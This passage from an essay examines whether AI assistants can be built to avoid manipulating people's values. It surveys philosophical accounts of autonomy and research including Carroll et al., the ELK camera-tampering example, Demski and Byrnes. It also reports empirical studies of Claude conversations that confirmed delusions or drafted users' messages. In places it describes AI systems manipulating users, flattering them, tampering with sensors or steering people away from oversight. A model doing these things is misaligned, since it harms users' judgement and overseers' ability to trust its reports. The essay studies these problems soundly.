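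This is a strong objection to total indifference, but a philosophy teacher can want a student to understand an argument without wanting her to accept it. An examiner marks Nadia on whether she can state the case for impartiality and the best reply to it, and a student on either side can get full marks. A commenter proposed almost the same approach for AI to Byrnes. The AI would try to make people fully understand its evidence and arguments, but it wouldn't try to work around a prior conviction that still led them to reject the conclusion.

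Another commenter offered a more detailed version, in which the AI could influence people's beliefs only in ways permitted for the situation. It might help with the questions people had asked, without considering what they would later do with the answers. It could sometimes raise a concern unprompted, if it did so openly and without pushing hard. For instance, an AI that disagreed with a plan would leave a note explaining its worry, and wouldn't quietly frame the discussion to get a different plan. The commenter granted that this might make the help worse, but thought an AI with such narrow aims would do most of what people need.

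That seems right for Nadia's lessons, but short-term aims can still do harm. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) give the example of clickbait, which attracts clicks at once but loses the reader's trust later. A system that looks only one step ahead always chooses clickbait, while one that looks further may not. So the aim has to be narrow in subject as well as in time. An assistant rewarded for Nadia's understanding tonight has much less reason to exhaust her than one rewarded for her attention tonight.

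Sincerity doesn't guarantee good teaching, either. As another reader told Byrnes, a conspiracy theorist may also be a well-meaning nerd who desperately wants people to understand, and may feel no different from a good teacher. The rule also forbids help that people often want. Nadia would be glad to lose her standard of thinness, and if she asks for help with that, the assistant has to aim for a particular change in what she values, as her therapist does.

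### Putting it to her possible future selves

If the assistant may not settle which values are best, perhaps Nadia can, as long as the decision isn't left only to the version of her that the assistant has already influenced. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, sketched a similar proposal in an appendix to *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report on a related problem. The report considers an AI that predicts what cameras will show and picks plans whose predicted pictures look good. Some of those plans work by tampering with the cameras. The AI may "know" this, and the problem is how to get it to report the tampering.

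A commenter on Byrnes's essay, who had low confidence in the summary, said the appendix would have the AI consider each action it might take and the future self the person would become as a result. The AI would act only if those future selves, taken together, approved of the action. Each self would choose who should count as the next one, and could hand over to someone wiser. All of them could question an AI that answers honestly, and the person could decide in advance to ignore selves with crazy beliefs or appalling histories.

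The commenter's first example is an advertisement for paperclips so irresistible that anyone who sees it will be delighted that the world is filling up with paperclips. But most of the future selves never saw it. They ask the honest AI what the world looks like in the branch where they saw it, and they hate the answer, so the AI doesn't show the advertisement.

Suppose the assistant could give Nadia the lessons, run the campaign, run an opposite campaign for putting family first, or do nothing. Ten years later, the Nadia who went through the campaign is grateful for it, but the Nadias from the other three futures are disgusted when they hear about the double shifts. All four would probably view the lessons more favorably. Asking all four takes account of the method as well as the result, without treating any one life as the standard.

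The outcome depends on how the assistant weights the possibilities. In the commenter's other example, an AI can give someone experiences that change how much she cares about cats compared with dogs, each having half the effect of the last. If experiences favouring cats and dogs are equally available, her possible future views are spread evenly around her present one, and a reasonable way of combining them gives her present view. But if one powerful experience would move her one unit towards cats and nothing would move her towards dogs, giving equal weight to having it and never having it gives a view half a unit closer to cats. The experience may deserve less weight if it would be very elaborate to arrange, and more if it would be very elaborate to avoid.

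Counting is a problem here, as it was for lists of goals. If ninety-seven of the assistant's hundred options are slightly different versions of the campaign, the ninety-seven future versions of Nadia who are grateful for it will outvote the other three. The commenter says that the report acknowledges such difficulties, and recalls that at least one researcher who studied the sketch further came to doubt that it would be enough. The commenter also expects the sketch to give terrible results with extremely superhuman AI if people only ever defer to future humans, and hopes that people could hand over to a trustworthy AI before then.

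The future selves' judgments are also only as reliable as their information. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl et al., 2026) proves that no training method based only on feedback about an agent's behaviour is guaranteed to produce an honest agent, even if the feedback is perfect. The agent may instead learn to give whatever answers people would judge to be true. The theorem doesn't rule out training that usually works, or methods that examine the AI's internals. But an assistant that could fool all the future Nadias would pass this test whatever campaign it ran.

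### Asking Nadia herself

Asking the actual Nadia would be simpler, but her answer may depend on when the assistant asks. Carroll and colleagues illustrate this with Alice, who has health problems and tells her AI to refuse any future requests she makes for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget that instruction and order her a burger.

The usual mathematical model of an AI's task has states of the world, actions, rules for how actions change the state, and a single reward function. Carroll and colleagues add the person's cognitive state, $\theta$ (theta), which covers anything that affects her evaluations, such as preferences, beliefs and moods. The AI's actions can change $\theta$ as well as the world. The value of a course of events is then

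$$\sum_{t} R_{\theta}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$$

where $s_t$ is the state at time $t$, $a_t$ is the AI's action, and $R_\theta$ is the reward as a person in cognitive state $\theta$ would judge it. The formula is incomplete until somebody decides whose $\theta$ to use.

Carroll and colleagues' main example is Bob, whose AI can show him conspiracy theories. At first, he rates being shown them at −100. After the first showing, he is a conspiracy theorist and rates each further one at +100. Leaving him alone scores 0. If each showing is scored by Bob's preferences at the time, the total is 0 after two showings and positive after three, so the AI converts him. If every showing is scored by his final preferences, the total is positive after just one. Carroll and colleagues think that training chatbots on people's ratings of finished answers resembles this second rule, which would help to explain why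 such chatbots flatter people.

If Bob's initial self judges everything, the AI leaves him alone. But if he was a conspiracy theorist at the start, the AI keeps him one, and if he somehow recovers, it converts him back.

Fixing the judge doesn't remove the incentive to change the person either. In a case adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek longs to be a poet even though it wouldn't make him happy. An AI loyal to that ambition coaxes him into it, and he then becomes someone who hates being a poet and rates every further day of it at −10. The ideal Nadia would be no safer as a judge. She might want the actual Nadia to take a job in famine relief that left her too hardened to care about famines.

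Carroll and colleagues also point out that changing the story without changing the mathematics can reverse people's intuitions. If philosophy seminars replace the conspiracy theories in Bob's example, the same numbers apply to a student who loathes her first class and grows to love the subject, and far fewer people will object. A rule based only on the numbers must treat both cases the same way, so somebody has to tell the AI which kind of change is taking place.

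They compared eight ways of choosing the judge, including the selves a person would have become without the AI, and found that each either encourages bad influence or forbids nearly everything. Their most cautious suggestion allows a policy only if every version of themselves the person could become likes it at least as much as doing nothing. Kanwal and Tran object that doing nothing always passes this test and will often be the only policy that does. One possible Nadia who hated the idea of impartial morality would be enough to rule out the philosophy lessons.

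Kanwal and Tran let the final self judge within limits. Her dissatisfaction with what happened must not exceed a set amount. The AI must also keep its influence within a set limit, must not make her factual errors worse on matters that shape her preferences, and must not leave her short-term wants too much at odds with her deeper values. When it is unsure what she wants, it should favour keeping her options open. These limits would stop most cults, whose converts approve in hindsight but have usually changed too much and too fast. They wouldn't stop the famine campaign, in which every story was true and Nadia changed no more than she might have with a tutor. Kanwal and Tran present the scheme as a starting point and don't settle how large each limit should be or how to measure most of the quantities.

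Asking in advance works better if the question is about the method. In October Nadia can't say which conclusion she will be glad to have reached in March. But she can say that she wants to hear both sides, doesn't want to discuss famine at midnight, and wants to know if the assistant has a view of its own. A commenter on Byrnes's essay observed that people consent to being worked on all the time, in therapy or coaching. Someone replied that quite a few of them later decide that the coach manipulated them. People who agree beforehand are predicting the coach's character and skill, and their consent doesn't cover everything the coach might do.

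Another commenter would tell an obedient AI not to do anything people would themselves consider manipulation, and to report borderline cases. In one example, the AI admits to liking pink ponies and says it will keep presenting futures in ways that show how wonderful ponies are. The user can then accept this or tell it to stop. A sceptic answered that an AI which really wanted ponies would steer people away from asking, or arrange for someone easier to ask. This objection is a reason to make sure the assistant starts with no stake in the conclusion.

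### What each criterion gets wrong

For the philosophy lessons, it seems best for Nadia to agree beforehand to the subject and methods, and for the assistant to try to help her understand the arguments without trying to settle what she concludes. This arrangement permits the lessons however much they change her. It forbids the deliberate campaign because she never agreed to it and it aimed at a conclusion. It could still allow the accidental campaign if she had agreed to late-night reading, and a limit on total influence would prevent only the larger accidents.

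| Criterion | What it wrongly permits | What it wrongly forbids |
|---|---|---|
| Her values stay close to what they would be if the assistant had done nothing | Copying whatever manipulation others would have carried out | The lessons, and blocking advertisers at her request |
| The same comparison, a minute at a time | A slow campaign | A single argument that changes her mind at once |
| Her values move no further than with a human tutor | A campaign that moves her no further than that | Lessons much better than a human tutor's |
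| The assistant pushes only towards what she would conclude on ideal reflection | A campaign for the right conclusion | A good argument that leads her away from it for a while |
| The assistant doesn't aim at what she ends up valuing | Harm as a side effect of gripping material | Help she asks for in losing a value she dislikes |
| Her possible future selves approve on the whole | A campaign whose many versions dominate the vote | Lessons that only those who took them can appreciate |
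| Her earlier self approves of the result | Holding her to values she would have outgrown | Changes she would have come to welcome |
| Her later self approves of the result | Any campaign that works thoroughly enough | Sound lessons that leave her dissatisfied |
| Every possible self likes it at least as much as doing nothing | Leaving her to other people's manipulation | Almost everything, including the lessons |
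| She agreed to the method in advance | Methods she didn't understand when she agreed | Help she wouldn't have thought to ask for |

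## Is the definition circular?

Nadia's agreement in October protects her only if nobody had manipulated her before October. The extended measure needs the same proviso, and this seems to make its definition circular:

1. A person governs her values if she can endorse them on reflection.
2. Her reflection counts only if nobody manipulated it.
3. Manipulation is whatever reduces a person's capacity to govern her values.

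Elsa came to love jazz in a cult that used drugs and psychological techniques on her. She knows this, and after reflecting calmly, she sincerely approves of what they did for her. So she governs this value if her reflection counts, and it counts if the cult didn't manipulate it. But the cult manipulated it only if it reduced her capacity to govern her values, which returns us to the original question of whether she governs this one.

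Let $G$ be 1 if Elsa governs her love of jazz and 0 if she doesn't, and let $M$ be 1 if the cult manipulated her and 0 if it didn't. Since she endorses her love of jazz, the first two lines give $G = 1 - M$, and the third gives $M = 1 - G$. These are the same equation, and it has two solutions: either the cult manipulated her and she doesn't govern her love of jazz, or it didn't and she does. Elsa's old friend and the cult's recruiter could therefore accept all three lines and still disagree about whether the cult manipulated her.

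Dictionaries are circular too, but they work because readers already know some of the words. An assistant computing Elsa's score also needs something that the circular definition doesn't supply. Otherwise, an assistant rewarded for high scores could always pick whichever solution gives the higher score.

### Higher and higher endorsements

Philosophers know an older form of this problem as a regress. In Frankfurt's hierarchy, a person's higher-order desires determine which of her ordinary desires are her own. In *Free Agency* (1975), Gary Watson asked what makes the higher-order desires her own. He argued that they are only more desires, so they add to the conflict but have no special standing in it. A person might have several of them and not care which one prevails. Adding a third level to endorse the second would raise the same question about the third, and so on.

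Frankfurt foresaw this and replied that a person can stop the series by committing herself decisively to one desire. Watson called that arbitrary, because it amounts to refusing to go any further. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Personal Autonomy*, Frankfurt later appealed instead to satisfaction, in which the person feels no restlessness or resistance about what moves her. Neither reply helps with Elsa, who is both decisive and satisfied. She may well be more satisfied than Daniel, who learned to love jazz by listening to it but still sometimes finds drum solos pointless.

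Watson's account distinguishes what a person values from what she merely desires. Her values are the principles and ends that she would say make for a good and defensible life if asked "in a cool and non-self-deceptive moment". She can step back from any of them, but only by relying on others. If she stepped back from all of them at once, she would have no standpoint left to judge from. This ends the regress, since there is no higher standpoint to consult. But the cult changed Elsa's standpoint itself, and she can describe the new one in a cool moment.

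This is Callard's point that people can assess themselves only with the values they already have, and she also applies it to testing a single value. Suppose someone has exactly three values and wants to test the first. If she uses that value to judge, the judgment is biased in its favor. If she sets it aside, she learns what a different person, one with only the other two values, ought to think.

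The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2018) considers the desire to govern oneself, which perhaps nobody could disown. That desire might stop the regress, but if it lies behind everything a person does, it is also present when she fails to govern herself, so it can't distinguish governing herself from failing to. The entry also notes that philosophers who accept that someone could be brainwashed into endorsing her motives often add conditions about how the endorsement arose. They then find it very hard to say which reasoning supports autonomy without relying on the idea of autonomy, which would make the definition circular.

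Some philosophers conclude that an account of autonomy should not start with endorsement. *Autonomy, Regress, and Manipulation* attributes this view to Sarah Buss and Peter Railton, and argues against them that autonomy rests on a person's nature as a rationally reflective being. Even if that is right, a designer would still have to distinguish rational reflection from a good imitation of it.

### Judging a value by its history

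If Elsa's present state of mind can't settle the matter, perhaps her past can. The philosopher Alfred Mele has argued for this using cases of covertly implanted values. In one, described in a review of his book, *Alfred R. Mele, Manipulated Agents. A Window to Moral Responsibility*, neuroscientists alter Sally's brain so that her values exactly match Chuck's. Each then murders an innocent person. Mele holds Chuck responsible but not Sally, and since their values are now the same, the difference must lie in how they acquired them. Mele's subject is moral responsibility, but the same point applies here, because any score based only on a person's present values would treat Chuck and Sally alike.

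A popular explanation is that the neuroscientists bypassed Sally's capacities to assess, endorse and sustain her values. *On the manipulator-focused response to manipulation cases* adds that many everyday influences may also bypass these capacities, so bypassing doesn't always remove responsibility. For example, Nadia never critically assessed her fondness for her grandmother's cooking, but nobody manipulated her into it. A designer would therefore have to say which kinds of bypassing matter. The obvious answer is the kinds that reduce self-governance, which is the third line of the circle.

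Gerald Dworkin's early theory had the same problem. As Vice quotes it, a person's identification with her desires must not come from influences that make the process "in some way alien to the individual". But a theory of autonomy is supposed to explain what makes an influence alien.

John Christman tried to improve on this in *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991), with a test based on how a person would react to the way a desire developed. The test has three conditions, which Mele quotes in *History and Personal Autonomy* (1993): the person did not resist the desire's development when she attended to it, or would not have resisted if she had attended to it; factors that inhibit self-reflection did not produce this lack of resistance; and her reflection was at least minimally rational and free of self-deception.

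Daniel passes easily. Nadia's standard of thinness probably fails, because if she had noticed at fourteen how her classmates were shaping her, she might well have objected. Elsa passes the first condition, since she knows how the cult works and doesn't mind, so her case depends on the second. Christman anticipated cases like hers when he criticised a similar test of Robert Young's. He argued that conditioning might be so strong that a person would still identify with a desire after learning where it came from. He also observed that manipulators could shape an entire life coherently, so it isn't enough to check that a desire fits with the rest of someone's character. His second condition is meant to catch such cases, but it can do so only if somebody can say what inhibits reflection.

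His 2009 version keeps the gap. A value passes if the person wouldn't feel alienated from it when she reflected on its history under a variety of conditions and without "reflection-distorting factors". Feeling alienated means roughly that she couldn't fit the value into an acceptable story of her life. This test is easier for ordinary people to meet. According to a review of *The Politics of Persons*, the book in which it appears, Christman doesn't require people to be able to reject commitments that define them. Nadia's love for her sister would pass, though it scored zero on the reflection channel.

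Quante (*Autonomous by default*, 2012) asks whose standards this imagined reflection should use. If they are Elsa's, she will judge her present outlook by that same outlook and approve of it. If they are general standards that seem plausible to an observer, the cult may fail the test, but the test then risks neglecting Elsa's individuality, which looking at her biography was supposed to capture.

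### Nobody chooses her first values

Christman starts from the fact that no one is self-made. When Nadia was three, her parents taught her to share her toys. They couldn't ask whether she endorsed generosity, because she had no settled values yet. If values count as hers only when she adopted them through unmanipulated reflection, her first values don't count. Neither do her later ones, since she used the first to assess them.

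In a recent paper, Mele asks how an ordinary child first becomes morally responsible, and compares children with "instant agents", imaginary beings that come into existence fully formed. Neither children nor instant agents have a past in which they could have chosen their starting point.

Some philosophers, called incompatibilists, accept the drastic conclusion that a person doesn't govern herself if causes beyond her control fully determine her motives. They think mind control only makes obvious a problem that everyone would have. This view avoids the circularity but doesn't help with scoring self-governance, because if ordinary upbringing and indoctrination both reduce it to zero, an assistant has no reason to prefer one to the other.

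Ammann's idea that a person should be able to change course avoids this problem, since people can reconsider values they never chose. Nadia's parents raised her to be generous, but they also taught her to ask why, sent her to school with other people's children and let her argue at dinner. A child born into Elsa's cult is taught to love jazz but given no such means of questioning it. The designer still has to say which means of revising their values a person needs.

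### Ways out of the circle

The most direct approach is to list what a person needs: access to evidence against what she believes, time to consider it, enough sleep, people to talk to outside the group, and the ability to leave without losing her home or all her friends. An observer can check most of these without using the word "manipulation". The cult scores badly on nearly all of them, so the list rules out one of the two solutions for Elsa, and the definition is no longer circular.

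But the list needs a justification. *Personal Autonomy* calls accounts incomplete if they simply stipulate that certain influences pervert a person's reasoning, because they don't explain why those influences matter and others don't. Christman raises a harder problem. He says that for any process stipulated to destroy autonomy, he can imagine a person who autonomously wants her choices formed that way. For example, a woman might think for ten years and then enter a silent convent with no newspapers and few visitors. The list would count this as a loss of self-governance. If the designer adds an exception for people who freely chose such conditions, the definition becomes circular again.

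Quante suggests a sensible way to use an incomplete list. People should count as autonomous by default, and anyone who doubts it in a particular case must give a specific reason. He thinks nobody can be sure of having identified every possible challenge, but that ordinary practice can manage without that certainty. This suits doctors and judges quite well, but not an assistant with a strong incentive to change people's values. Such an assistant would search for influences missing from the list, and the people it influenced that way would still count as autonomous by default.

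The AI safety researcher Abram Demski offers another approach in *Legitimate Deliberation*. He starts from a principle of the philosopher Bas van Fraassen, under which a rational person trusts her own future opinions. In symbols,

$$P_{\text{now}}\left(X \mid P_{\text{later}}(X) = p\right) = p$$

where $P_{\text{now}}(X)$ is how likely she thinks $X$ is today, and $P_{\text{later}}(X)$ is how likely she will think it is later. If Nadia learned that she would be 90% sure of something tomorrow, she should become 90% sure of it now. It follows that her present opinion should equal the average of the opinions she expects to reach. Suppose she is 60% sure that the canteen's beef comes from a cruel farm, and an inspector's report is equally likely to leave her 90% or 30% sure. The average is 60%, so she obeys the principle.

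People are right not to trust all their future opinions. Nadia doesn't defer to what she will believe next year about yesterday's lunch, because by then she will have forgotten it. Nor does she defer to the opinion she will have of her driving after six drinks. Demski calls a way of revising opinions legitimate if the opinions it produces deserve such trust, and he extends the idea to value judgements. Many people refuse heroin even though they know they would enjoy it and want more, because they don't regard the way it would change them as legitimate.

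He wants AI systems to trust their own future opinions selectively. An AI that trusted all of them would have the advantage of acting today on any correction it could predict people would make tomorrow. But it would also trust corrections that it had manipulated people into giving. An AI that discounted feedback obtained by manipulation would gain nothing by manipulating people, because it wouldn't believe the resulting conclusions.

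If Elsa had heard before her first meeting exactly how the cult works and how certain its members become, she would probably have refused to treat their certainty as a guide to the value of jazz. Daniel could also have predicted that weeks of listening would change his mind, but he would have taken that as a sign that he was missing something in jazz. So we can distinguish the two cases by what each person would have thought beforehand, even though both approve of the change afterward.

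Appealing to legitimacy only moves the circularity elsewhere, though. In a comment on Byrnes's essay, Demski says the word is a convenient label and not yet a deep account. He expects the full account to be as complex as human values, and lists dozens of features that might belong in it. For example, the reasoning survives attempts to disprove it, nobody aimed it at a particular conclusion, and the relevant people had a chance to object. One of his open questions is what counts as manipulating a human. Appealing to legitimacy still helps with Elsa, whose earlier self was free of the cult's influence, but not with the child born into the cult, who has no such earlier self.

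Demski hopes that an AI with a roughly correct idea of legitimacy would work with people to improve that idea, so that its errors shrank over time. He admits that ruling out many methods of manipulation but missing some could easily be catastrophic. He has sketched a training method in which a fast AI learns to predict what a slow but trustworthy process of deliberation would conclude. This would be valuable if it worked, but someone has to decide beforehand which slow process to trust.

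A third possibility is to accept a larger circle, in which people adjust their ideas of reflection, manipulation and self-governance to fit one another and many clear cases. Circular definitions sometimes work well. Google's original method for ranking web pages treated a page as important if important pages linked to it. It still produced a single set of scores, because every page also got a small share of importance regardless of its links. But spammers then built rings of pages that linked to one another and ranked higher than they deserved. A cult resembles such a ring, because its members all vouch for one another's judgement.

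So mutual support may produce more than one stable answer. A commenter on Byrnes's essay proposed working out a person's values from her possible futures, while using the values found so far to decide which futures are uncorrupted enough to count. The process would end when the values and the choice of futures stopped changing each other. If it starts by trusting Elsa's old friends, who distrust the cult, it excludes the cult's opinions and reaches a stable answer. If it starts by trusting the cult's elders, who dismiss the old friends as unable to understand, it excludes the friends' opinions and reaches a different stable answer.

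A commenter on *Legitimate Deliberation* raised a similar worry, that people's conflicting ideas of legitimacy could lead to end points each side would reject. The commenter would still make whatever choices seem legitimate at each step, and accept that a slightly different method would have ended elsewhere. That seems tolerable where reasonable people disagree, as they might about Finley's videos, but it isn't if the cult's answer is one of the stable ones. The widened circle therefore needs a starting point that the influence being examined hasn't affected.

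Finally, a designer could give up on defining manipulation and have the AI learn from people which interactions they consider manipulative. In a version Byrnes describes, the AI picks up an overall sense of good and bad interactions from people in general and from its own user. He thinks people already draw much of the everyday distinction this way, because they tend to call an influence "counsel" if they like it and "manipulation" if they don't. He adds that people should make this judgement beforehand, not in hindsight.

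This removes the logical circularity, since an AI can record a person's verdict whether or not she can define her terms. But circularity returns over time, because an AI that talks to millions of people affects their sense of what is normal, which then determines what it may do. Byrnes worries that an AI with some other strong goal would gradually shift those norms in its own favour, perhaps without intending to. One commenter was more hopeful, and thought human judgement would lead to a future that people like very much, even if it isn't the one they would most want. Judges who have had no contact with the AI would slow this feedback considerably, at least while such people are easy to find.

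### Is there anything to define?

All four approaches assume that "empowerment" and "manipulation" refer to something. In *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, Byrnes argues that they may not, or at least not to anything precise enough to be useful for aligning AI. He thinks the everyday ideas of both depend on a picture of free will as an uncaused cause.

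People often treat their feelings as properties of things, so that birthdays seem exciting in themselves. When they do this with surprise, some things seem unpredictable by nature, not just to an observer who lacks information. If such a thing reliably reaches some end by unpredictable steps, people say it wants that end. Someone watching a man drink coffee can't predict each movement of his hand, but she can predict that the coffee will reach his mouth. People notice the same pattern in their own minds and explain it by an inner self that does the wanting and isn't caused by anything else. Explaining the self's choices then seems to threaten its freedom. A man who learns that a hormone from his empty stomach is making him want lunch may feel a little like a puppet.

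In this picture, manipulation means that an act's causes trace back to someone else's free will. If Bob lies to a woman about what a button does and she presses it, people attribute the act to Bob and think of her as his instrument. They would blame him in the same way if he had brainwashed her into robbing a bank.

An uncaused self would solve most of the problems above. It would end the regress and could supply a person's first values, and manipulation would be any influence that preempted it. Some philosophers believe people have a special power to cause things without being determined to do so, but according to *Personal Autonomy*, the obscurities of this idea put most philosophers off. Byrnes thinks nothing in the intuitive picture accurately describes the world.

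Byrnes expects this to matter more as AI improves. The better an observer can model someone, the less sense it makes to say that her choices begin with her. A person stacking rocks doesn't wonder whether she is letting the rocks express themselves, and Byrnes suspects that a very capable AI would come to see people in a similar way. He considers the objection that mistaken intuitions are often harmless. For example, a NASA engineer can plan routes to the moon even though it seems to follow her as she walks home. But that intuition is harmless because she doesn't use it in her calculations. If an AI likewise didn't use the intuitive idea of manipulation when planning how to influence people, the idea wouldn't limit what it did.

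Byrnes also looked for a more rigorous replacement. Demski had proposed in an earlier essay that an agent is something whose ends are easier to predict than its means. This definition doesn't assume an uncaused self, but it doesn't exclude brainwashing. If an AI brainwashed someone into wanting paperclips, and that person then made ingenious plans to get them, they would still be an agent. Byrnes's current guess is that none of these concepts has a precise definition that would be useful in practice.

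One commenter replied that goals, at least, can be explained without anything uncaused. In control theory, the mathematics of systems that regulate themselves, a system controls for something if it pushes an error signal towards zero. A thermostat set to 19 degrees does this, and engineers can explain both how it works and who set it. Byrnes agreed that such well-defined concepts cover much of what people mean by wanting, but held that the everyday idea also includes something uncaused.

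The commenter is right that this part is dispensable. But control theory, like goal-based power, doesn't account for whether anyone had the right to change the goal. If somebody turns a thermostat up from 19 to 23 degrees, it controls for 23 just as well as it did for 19, whether or not that person was entitled to change the setting.

Another reply described deception in terms of beliefs, preferences and predictable effects, without mentioning free will. In this description, one party tells another falsehoods or half-truths that predictably give her false beliefs, and she acts on them in a way that serves the first party's preferences. Byrnes answered that he had meant the free-will argument to show that a precise definition of manipulation might not exist, not to prove it, and that each proposed definition had to be argued against separately.

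The commenter's version seems sound as a definition of deception, and it isn't circular, because the facts provide a standard outside the person's own judgement. The story about the cruel farm is false whatever Nadia thinks of it. So the extended measure can protect her beliefs about matters of fact without first resolving the circularity. Protecting her values is harder. Every story in the famine campaign was true, and if the stories left her with no false beliefs, the campaign wouldn't count as deception under this definition.

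A third commenter argued indirectly that a precise definition exists. A general intelligence probably solves large problems by splitting them into smaller ones. If the parts working on the smaller problems kept overwriting one another's goals, the system would achieve little. So any working intelligence must have some rule against manipulation among its parts, and that rule might be the missing definition. Byrnes doubted that minds have such separate parts, and thought people simply keep their larger aims in mind while they work on the details. Others pointed out that people often lose sight of them.

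Even if such a rule were found, it would probably protect goals that something else had already fixed. For example, a part that plans the route to the shop needs to keep that goal until it has finished. Byrnes similarly points out that an AI that wants only paperclips has a simple reason to resist interference, since there would be fewer paperclips if it stopped wanting them. Nadia, however, is still finding out what she wants, and a rule that kept her values exactly as they were in October would have ruled out the philosophy lessons.

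## Can gains and losses in this capacity be measured in practice?

Researchers can look for the effects of manipulation without defining it precisely. They have rated people's conversations with AI assistants, scored the assistants' behaviour, and tested how people manage when they no longer have the AI. Most of this work measures outcomes, such as a false belief or a message somebody regrets sending. Some of it measures whether people exercise their judgement, or how well they perform a skill unaided. The capacity to govern one's own values is harder to measure, though existing experiments have most of the elements a test would need.

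### Distorted beliefs, judgements and actions

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million conversations with the assistant Claude from one week of December 2025. Sharma and McCain were at Anthropic, which makes Claude, when they wrote the paper. The paper calls a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements aren't true to her own values, or her actions don't fit those values.

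The paper's example is someone deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. An assistant might lead her to believe that the forest is degraded scrubland, which distorts her beliefs. It might pressure her, without her noticing, into putting economic needs above the environment, which distorts her value judgement. Or she might know the facts and care about the forest, but be short of time and have the assistant write her public comment. If the comment misstates her position, it distorts her action.

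A transcript seldom shows what someone values, so the study mostly measures whether a conversation could have led to one of these distortions. The potential for distorted value judgements is mild if the user occasionally asks what the AI thinks is right, and severe if she systematically hands her moral judgement over to it. For beliefs, the potential is severe if the AI confirms a delusion or makes things up.

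One version of Claude discarded conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger version rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. Over 95% of the stronger version's ratings fell within one level of a human's. That is a lenient standard on a four-level scale, since a rater who always answered "mild" would meet it in every case except the severe ones. The first version also discarded a little over a tenth of the conversations it should have kept. Sharma and colleagues say the method gives a broad picture rather than precise rates.

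The study found severe potential for distorted beliefs in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such conversations daily. Severe potential for each of the other two kinds of distortion was rarer, but still appeared in more than 1 in 10,000 conversations. If moderate cases are included, about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had potential for at least one kind of distortion, compared with under 1% in software development.

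The assistant seldom invented falsehoods and more often agreed with what the user already thought. For example, it told people who believed someone was stalking them that their evidence was "CONFIRMED". These conversations tended to escalate. When users were making value judgements, they nearly always asked for a verdict, and the assistant gave one, calling their partners "toxic" or "narcissistic". When users were deciding how to act, it often wrote complete messages for them to send to partners or relatives.

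Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that a distortion had happened, such as someone acting on a false belief or expressing regret. They found such signs for beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and for actions in 0.018%. Some people who had sent messages drafted by the AI came back to say "it wasn't me". They found no cases for value judgements, but the method could hardly have found any, because it depends on the person noticing the distortion and saying so in the same conversation. Someone whose values an assistant had thoroughly changed would see nothing to regret.

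To look for a trend, they rated over 500,000 conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 on which users had clicked thumbs up or thumbs down. The share with moderate or severe potential rose over the year, most sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10%. It also rose within the riskiest subjects, so a shift towards those subjects can't fully explain the increase. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 at about the time of the increase, but the rise took several months, and other causes are plausible. People may have grown more willing to confide in the assistant. Fewer people may also have left feedback about failures at ordinary tasks as these became less frequent, which would make personal conversations a larger share of the sample.

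### What users approve of, and what training rewards

Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three distortions got more thumbs up than average, as did conversations in which the user had apparently adopted a false belief. Approval was well below average when the user's judgements or actions had actually been distorted, but this is partly a result of the method, because raters often identified those cases by the user's regret.

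Such ratings matter because developers often train assistants with a preference model, which learns to predict which of two replies people would prefer. Sharma and colleagues tested one that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. They wrote 360 artificial conversations likely to draw disempowering replies, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 produce 32 replies to each, and selected the reply the preference model scored highest from larger and larger samples. If the model favoured disempowering replies, their share of the selected replies would have risen as the samples grew, but it barely changed in either direction. Training on that model probably wouldn't make an assistant much more disempowering, but it wouldn't fix the problem either. The result is somewhat noisy because the grader sometimes rated apparently equivalent replies differently.

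### What the transcripts leave unmeasured

Sharma and colleagues say that their definition "concerns outcomes, not capacities". By this definition, a person whose public comment misstates her view is disempowered on that occasion, even if she is still as able as before to write her own. In a footnote, they consider rating people's capacity to sense what matters to them, but choose to rate the judgements it produces.

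The ratings can therefore understate or overstate a person's capacity. Suppose Nadia asks Claude whether she would be wrong to skip her cousin's wedding, and accepts its answer without examining it. Raters may flag the conversation, but the next day she might argue the question through with her sister and change her mind. If she had instead lost the capacity by leaving her decisions to an assistant for a decade, each conversation might still look excellent, with accurate facts and several points of view.

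The study does include a rating for dependence, which picked out people who asked the assistant whether to shower or eat first. This rating comes closest to measuring the capacity, but a transcript shows only that someone asked, not whether they could have decided without asking. The researchers also didn't link each person's conversations together, so they couldn't observe anyone getting better or worse. They recommend interviews, studies across many sessions, and randomised trials.

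### Scoring the assistant

Another approach is to test the assistant's behaviour. For *HumanAgencyBench*, Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025) chose six behaviours that they think support people's agency, and used a language model to help write 500 test messages for each. A second model marked each reply by deducting points from ten.

| Behaviour | What the simulated user does | Average score of 25 models |
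|---|---|---|
| Ask clarifying questions | Makes a request that lacks crucial information | 24.2% |
| Avoid value manipulation | States an unusual value that conflicts with something like money | 42.1% |
| Correct misinformation | Slips one false statement into a dense paragraph | 39.6% |
| Defer important decisions | Asks the assistant to make a major life decision | 39.2% |
| Encourage learning | Asks for guidance towards an answer, without the answer itself | 33.5% |
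| Maintain social boundaries | Asks the assistant to be, say, a boyfriend or a financial adviser | 33.0% |

In one learning test, a statistics student wants help working out why a measure of fit keeps falling as she adds variables. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which asked her what the measure penalises and suggested a small experiment, scored ten, while Claude 3 Haiku, which explained the answer, scored zero. To check the model's marking, Sturgeon and colleagues had 468 people assess 900 replies. These people disagreed considerably, and the model's marks were closer to their average than a typical individual's.

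Newer models weren't reliably better. The Claude 3.5 models scored around 90% on social boundaries, but the Claude 4 models scored between 12% and 24%. Anthropic's models supported agency best overall but were the worst at avoiding value manipulation, scoring 25.1% compared with 56.2% for Meta's. Newer models have since replaced the most recent ones in the comparison, such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1.

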